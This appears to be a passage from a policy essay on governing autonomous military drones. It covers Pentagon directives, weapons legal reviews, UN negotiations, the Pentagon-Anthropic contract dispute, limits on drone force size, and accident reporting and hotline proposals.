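On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum ordering the Pentagon to update the directive again within 90 days and to review it every year, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*. The deadline was 3 September, but no new version seems to have become public by early December. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the directive's definitions because people still disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means.

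The memorandum calls for AI systems that "respect the chain of command", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which carries an Associated Press report. This is a sensible protection against rogue officers and disobedient machines, but it doesn't protect against a command error, because an obedient drone will carry out the order for Area 14.

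The Pentagon had already revised its targeting doctrine in April, without announcing it. Bloomberg reviewed the document, and NDTV carried its report under the title *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. According to the doctrine, a human in the loop currently initiates actions, but in future systems AI would initiate them while people monitor. The doctrine also states that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. The official's statement and the doctrine can both be true, because the official was describing current practice and the doctrine's passages on greater autonomy concern future systems. The new edition also includes more about reducing harm to civilians.

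People also have to apply the rules. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements did not match the department's guidelines for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the project after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The office that teaches these guidelines had filled three of its ten posts. The sample is small, some projects were at an early stage, and the guidelines are a memo, which binds officials less than a directive. But if nobody monitors a command system, a wrong setting could stay in it for years, as the wrong label at Minab stayed in a database.

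### Legal reviews of new weapons

Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that develops or buys a new weapon, or a new means or method of warfare, to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. China, Russia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom have joined the protocol. The United States has not, but Directive 3000.09 requires similar legal reviews. States do not have to publish the results, and many are not known to carry out reviews regularly.

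A review covers how a state expects to use the weapon. The protocol's drafters did not expect states to foresee every misuse, since soldiers can misuse almost any weapon. A lawyer could therefore be correct to approve drones that recognise military vehicles and stay within a chosen area, even if someone later chose the wrong area.

Lawyers could do more about command errors if they also reviewed the software that carries orders. This software is arguably part of a "means of warfare" because it determines how many weapons a single mistake can affect. They could ask whether the screen shows what an order covers, whether one person can release the whole force, and how long it takes to halt the drones. They might conclude that the drones are lawful in groups of 200 with a second officer checking each order, but not in a force of 10,000 under one officer.

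Reviews are difficult to time because a drone, unlike a rifle, may get new software every week. The directive requires a new senior review if changes to a weapon's algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets take it substantially outside the original approval. Smaller changes need tests to show they have not weakened critical safety features.

Suppose an army makes 50 updates a year, and each has a 1-in-1,000 chance of introducing a dangerous shared fault. The chance of at least one fault is 1 − 0.999<sup>50</sup>, or about 4.9 per cent. If lawyers and engineers fully review only the five largest updates and catch every fault in them, the chance is still about 4.4 per cent. Large updates are probably riskier than small ones, so the reviews would reduce the risk by more than this. But small changes can also introduce dangerous faults. Knight Capital's old program kept sending orders in 2012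 because engineers had moved its counter seven years earlier, and few people would have thought that change worth a full review.

On 28 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to complete legal reviews of weapons against drones within 10 days of receiving the necessary information, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. These rules are reasonable for defences that soldiers urgently need. But if an army applied the 10-day deadline to attack drones with weekly updates, a new version could arrive before lawyers had finished reviewing the previous one.

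Automatic tests could ease the problem, and the directive calls for them where feasible. The army could run every new version through the same few thousand simulated orders, including wrong ones, and send it to lawyers only if the drones attacked different targets, crossed a boundary or took longer to halt. The tests would miss faults that their designers had not thought to check for.

### Other governments' policies

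In 2022 China gave the UN experts a paper that separates unacceptable autonomous weapons from acceptable ones. An unacceptable weapon is lethal, has no human control at any stage, cannot be stopped once it starts, kills indiscriminately, and learns to do things people did not expect. The usual reading is that a weapon must have all five features, so a working halt button, which the drones over Area 14 have, would be enough to make it acceptable. China's policy would therefore forbid very few weapons, and probably none that an army would want.

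In its papers for the same experts, Russia says that existing law is sufficient and that each state should decide how to control its own weapons. It lists useful means of control, including limits on the types of target and on the time, territory and scale of use. A limit on scale could contain a command error, but Russia presents these limits as options for each state. If CSIS is right that Russia kept developing an autonomous drone despite the civilian casualties, the limits Russia chooses for itself are not very strict.

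Britain's policy, also from 2022, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. The amount depends on the weapon and the situation. This flexibility is defensible, because missile defence needs faster decisions than an attack on a town. But the policy alone does not establish whether one British officer could send 1,000 drones to an area.

Ukraine depends on drones for its defence and appears to have published no general rule as detailed as the American directive. It was nevertheless among the states that supported or would accept a protocol on autonomous weapons at the UN talks in November 2026, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), which cites The Guardian. Because Russia opposed the protocol, Ukraine did not have to accept limits that its enemy had refused.

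### The UN talks

The expert group's consensus of September 2026 covered elements of a possible set of rules but not whether the rules would be binding, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). The group had already agreed in its 2023 report that states should, where necessary, limit the types of target a weapon can attack and the duration, geographical scope and scale of its operation. These limits matter most for a command error, but the report gives no figures for them, so a state could comply with a limit as loose as one province and 50,000 drones.

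In November the convention's members met in Geneva for a five-day review conference. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations on binding rules. The convention decides by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block an agreement (Alabama Public Radio, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). More than 100 states wanted a treaty, LB.ua reports, while the United States and Russia opposed binding rules.

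The talks ended early on 21 November with a compromise. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the members agreed to "develop" an instrument instead, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The experts have two years and may recommend whether the instrument should be a binding protocol, A News reports. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the agreement a significant achievement, though UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. Campaigners called the mandate watered down. The agreement does not yet change the rules for an army deciding in 2027 how many drones to put under one officer.

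The General Assembly decides by majority, and few states openly object in its votes. Its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. The first resolution passed by 164 votes to 5, the 2024 resolution by 161 to 3, and the 2025 resolution by 156 to 5. In October 2026, 163 states supported a call to negotiate an instrument, according to a Red Cross statement quoted by A News. Assembly resolutions are not binding, and states that vote for negotiations do not commit themselves to accepting the result.

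### Arguments for and against a treaty

The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict the rest. Under restrictions it proposed in 2021, the remaining weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, and only where there are no civilians. Under these restrictions, the order to attack "any moving vehicle" would have been illegal even for Area 41, and drones built to comply would not have attacked cars or buses in Area 14 or anywhere else.

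A ban on targeting people would not be enough by itself, because the drones over Area 14 were searching for vehicles and the people who died were inside them. The restriction to military objects matters more for this accident, and complying with it requires software that can distinguish a bus from an armoured vehicle.

A treaty could also change what soldiers and manufacturers see as normal. An army might hesitate to release 1,000 drones over a populated area if its allies considered that unlawful, just as many armies gave up landmines. An army can also keep up its restraint more easily if its rivals have promised the same.

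States that oppose a treaty argue that international law already forbids attacks on civilians and requires precautions. That is true, and these rules apply to the commander in Area 14, but they do not specify how large a force one order may direct. The United States has also argued that autonomous weapons could reduce civilian deaths by being more precise, and that a broad ban would stop armies from finding out. This seems right for some weapons and tasks, though precision does not help when the order gives the wrong location.

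Cheating is a more serious difficulty. Within hours, a software change that no satellite or inspector would see can allow a drone that needed a person's approval to attack by itself. A government that kept its promise could lose a battle to one that did not. Inspectors can count missile silos, but they cannot easily establish what a drone will do when its radio is jammed.

The states that want a treaty could write one without the others. Campaigners and willing governments did this for landmines. The General Assembly did the same for nuclear weapons in 2017, when 122 states voted for a ban that no nuclear-armed state has joined. An agreement without the United States, Russia and China would leave out some of the armies most likely to build very large drone forces. Its members might also leave if they felt threatened. In 2025, five countries that border Russia decided to leave the landmine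 treaty.

### Limits set by AI companies

Some companies restrict how armies may use their AI models, but these limits can change quickly. In February 2025, Google revised its principles to remove a promise not to develop AI for weapons.

In 2026 such a limit led to a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, as they negotiated a $200 million contract. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful uses", but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to Business Today's *DC appeals court Pentagon blacklist against AI startup Anthropic. What it means?*. Hegseth held that the company must permit any use the Pentagon considers lawful. In March the government declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" under two laws, which let it bar contractors from using the company's products.

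Anthropic challenged both decisions and won one case. On 27 August a federal court in California found that the first designation was invalid and had unconstitutionally punished the company for speaking out, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the second by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department could reasonably worry that a defence system using Claude might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. The same article quotes Judge Karen Henderson's dissent, which argued that Congress meant the law for threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not for an American company that openly builds in safety restrictions.

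Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research, welcomed the ruling because "no private company will insert their opinions in the chain of command". On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 18 November, the government opposed the request (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse thinks the full court will probably grant a rehearing because it has reversed similar rulings before (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

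The dispute is mainly about who decides how an army may use a model. The typing mistake in Area 14 could still happen under either outcome, because ordinary software can send the number 14 to 1,000 drones without a language model. A company's refusal would matter more where a model translates orders, because it would keep a system of uncertain reliability out of that step, at least until the army found another supplier.

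The Washington ruling also points to a danger that does not depend on Anthropic's motives. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports that the government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate its model for government use after deployment, but that the court found it sufficient that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates. Any supplier of shared command software is in the same position, and an update can do harm by accident, as when one from CrowdStrike crashed millions of computers.

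### Ceilings on drones

Governments could also make narrower agreements aimed at accidents, such as a ceiling on the size of a drone force. The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe set a similar ceiling, allowing each of the two blocs 20,000 tanks. Inspectors could count tanks because they are large and take a long time to build. Small drones would be harder to count because they can be built quickly and take up little space. Ukraine expected to put two million FPV drones into use in 2025, or about 5,500 a day, so a ceiling of 10,000 would equal less than two days' supply. Inspectors would have a better chance of counting long-range drones, which need bigger factories and launch sites, but a ceiling of 10,000 would still have allowed the 1,000 drones over Area 14.

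A limit on the number of drones under one order would address the problem much better. It would force an army to divide its drones into separate groups. If the limit were 200 one-way attack drones, mistakenly typing 14 would cause at most 200 attacks, however many drones the army owned, unless several officers repeated the mistake.

Other states would find this limit almost impossible to verify. They could watch a demonstration in which the software blocks an officer's order to send 201 drones, but this would show only what the software did that day. Wreckage and radar tracks might reveal a violation after an attack, if investigators could show that all the drones had followed one order. But the limit does not depend much on trust, because it protects an army from its own mistakes even if the enemy has no such limit. The army would need a few more officers, and large attacks would start more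 slowly.

The United States will soon have a natural place to adopt such a ceiling. Hegseth created Project Agincourt on 30 September 2026 to prepare an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Vincent (2026) reported on 2 December, in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, that the project's leaders had issued guidance with near-term deadlines. A single command could set the same ceiling for every service, but it could also make it easier to put more drones under one order.

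### Reporting accidents and near-misses

Airlines became safer partly because pilots and mechanics report mistakes that did no harm. An army could likewise collect reports of wrong orders that its checks catch. If the checks stop 95 of every 100 wrong orders, there will be 19 near-misses for each one that gets through, so the army can learn much before anyone dies. The trading firm Knight Capital had such a warning in 2011, when test data entered its live trading, but it corrected only the system involved.

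Officers will hide near-misses if reporting them ends their careers. NASA has run a confidential reporting system for American aviation since 1976, largely to avoid this problem. Army inspectors could check officers' reports against the command system's logs, because an order that the software blocked should appear in both.

Governments would be much less willing to report to one another, because reports of near-misses would reveal their weaknesses. They might agree to report only accidents that killed civilians or crossed a border. Others could check these reports against UN monitors' casualty counts, satellite images and serial numbers on wreckage. Even an incomplete record would let researchers make a first estimate of how often wrong orders occur, which nobody outside the armed forces can do now.

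### Hotlines and explanations

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1971 to tell each other at once about any accidental or unauthorised incident that could lead to a nuclear explosion. A similar agreement for drones would have given the government in the Osmaniye example a number to call and required it to call. Verification is easy because each side can test the line every day and see whether the other answers.

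The BrahMos accident of March 2022 shows that a hotline is not enough. India and Pakistan already had a military hotline, yet Pakistani officials complained that they heard nothing for more than a day. India may not have known at first what had happened, or may have been embarrassed. An agreement could help by setting a deadline for the first call, such as ten minutes, and by letting the duty officer make it without waiting for ministers.

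The call also has to be believable. A government that had attacked Osmaniye on purpose could claim it was a mistake to gain time for more attacks. It would be much less likely to tell Turkish air defence where the remaining drones were and how to jam them. Sharing this information would save lives and support the claim of an accident. Armies would hate to do it, because the other side would keep what it learned, so they would need to decide in advance which secrets they could give up.

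After a mistaken attack, the attacked state will want evidence of what happened. The two governments could agree before any crisis that the attacker will stop launching drones, preserve its records and let a neutral team examine them. Iran investigated its own shooting down of Flight PS752, and the Canadian team's criticism of the result suggests why outsiders should take part.

Hashing, an established computing method, could make the records more trustworthy. Every hour, the army's computer would calculate a short code from its complete log of orders and send it to a neutral country. That country could learn nothing useful about the orders from the code, but changing even one character in the log would produce a different code. After an accident, the neutral team could recalculate the code from the log to check whether anyone had altered the log since that hour. An army could still record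 false orders from the start, but it would have to keep doing so every hour of the war.

A log that contained only coordinates near Osmaniye would look the same whether the attack was deliberate or accidental. If it also contained the battle plan for the area near Aleppo, a forecast of how many vehicles the drones would find there, and a halt order sent a few minutes into the attack, Turkey would have much better reason to believe the attack was a mistake.
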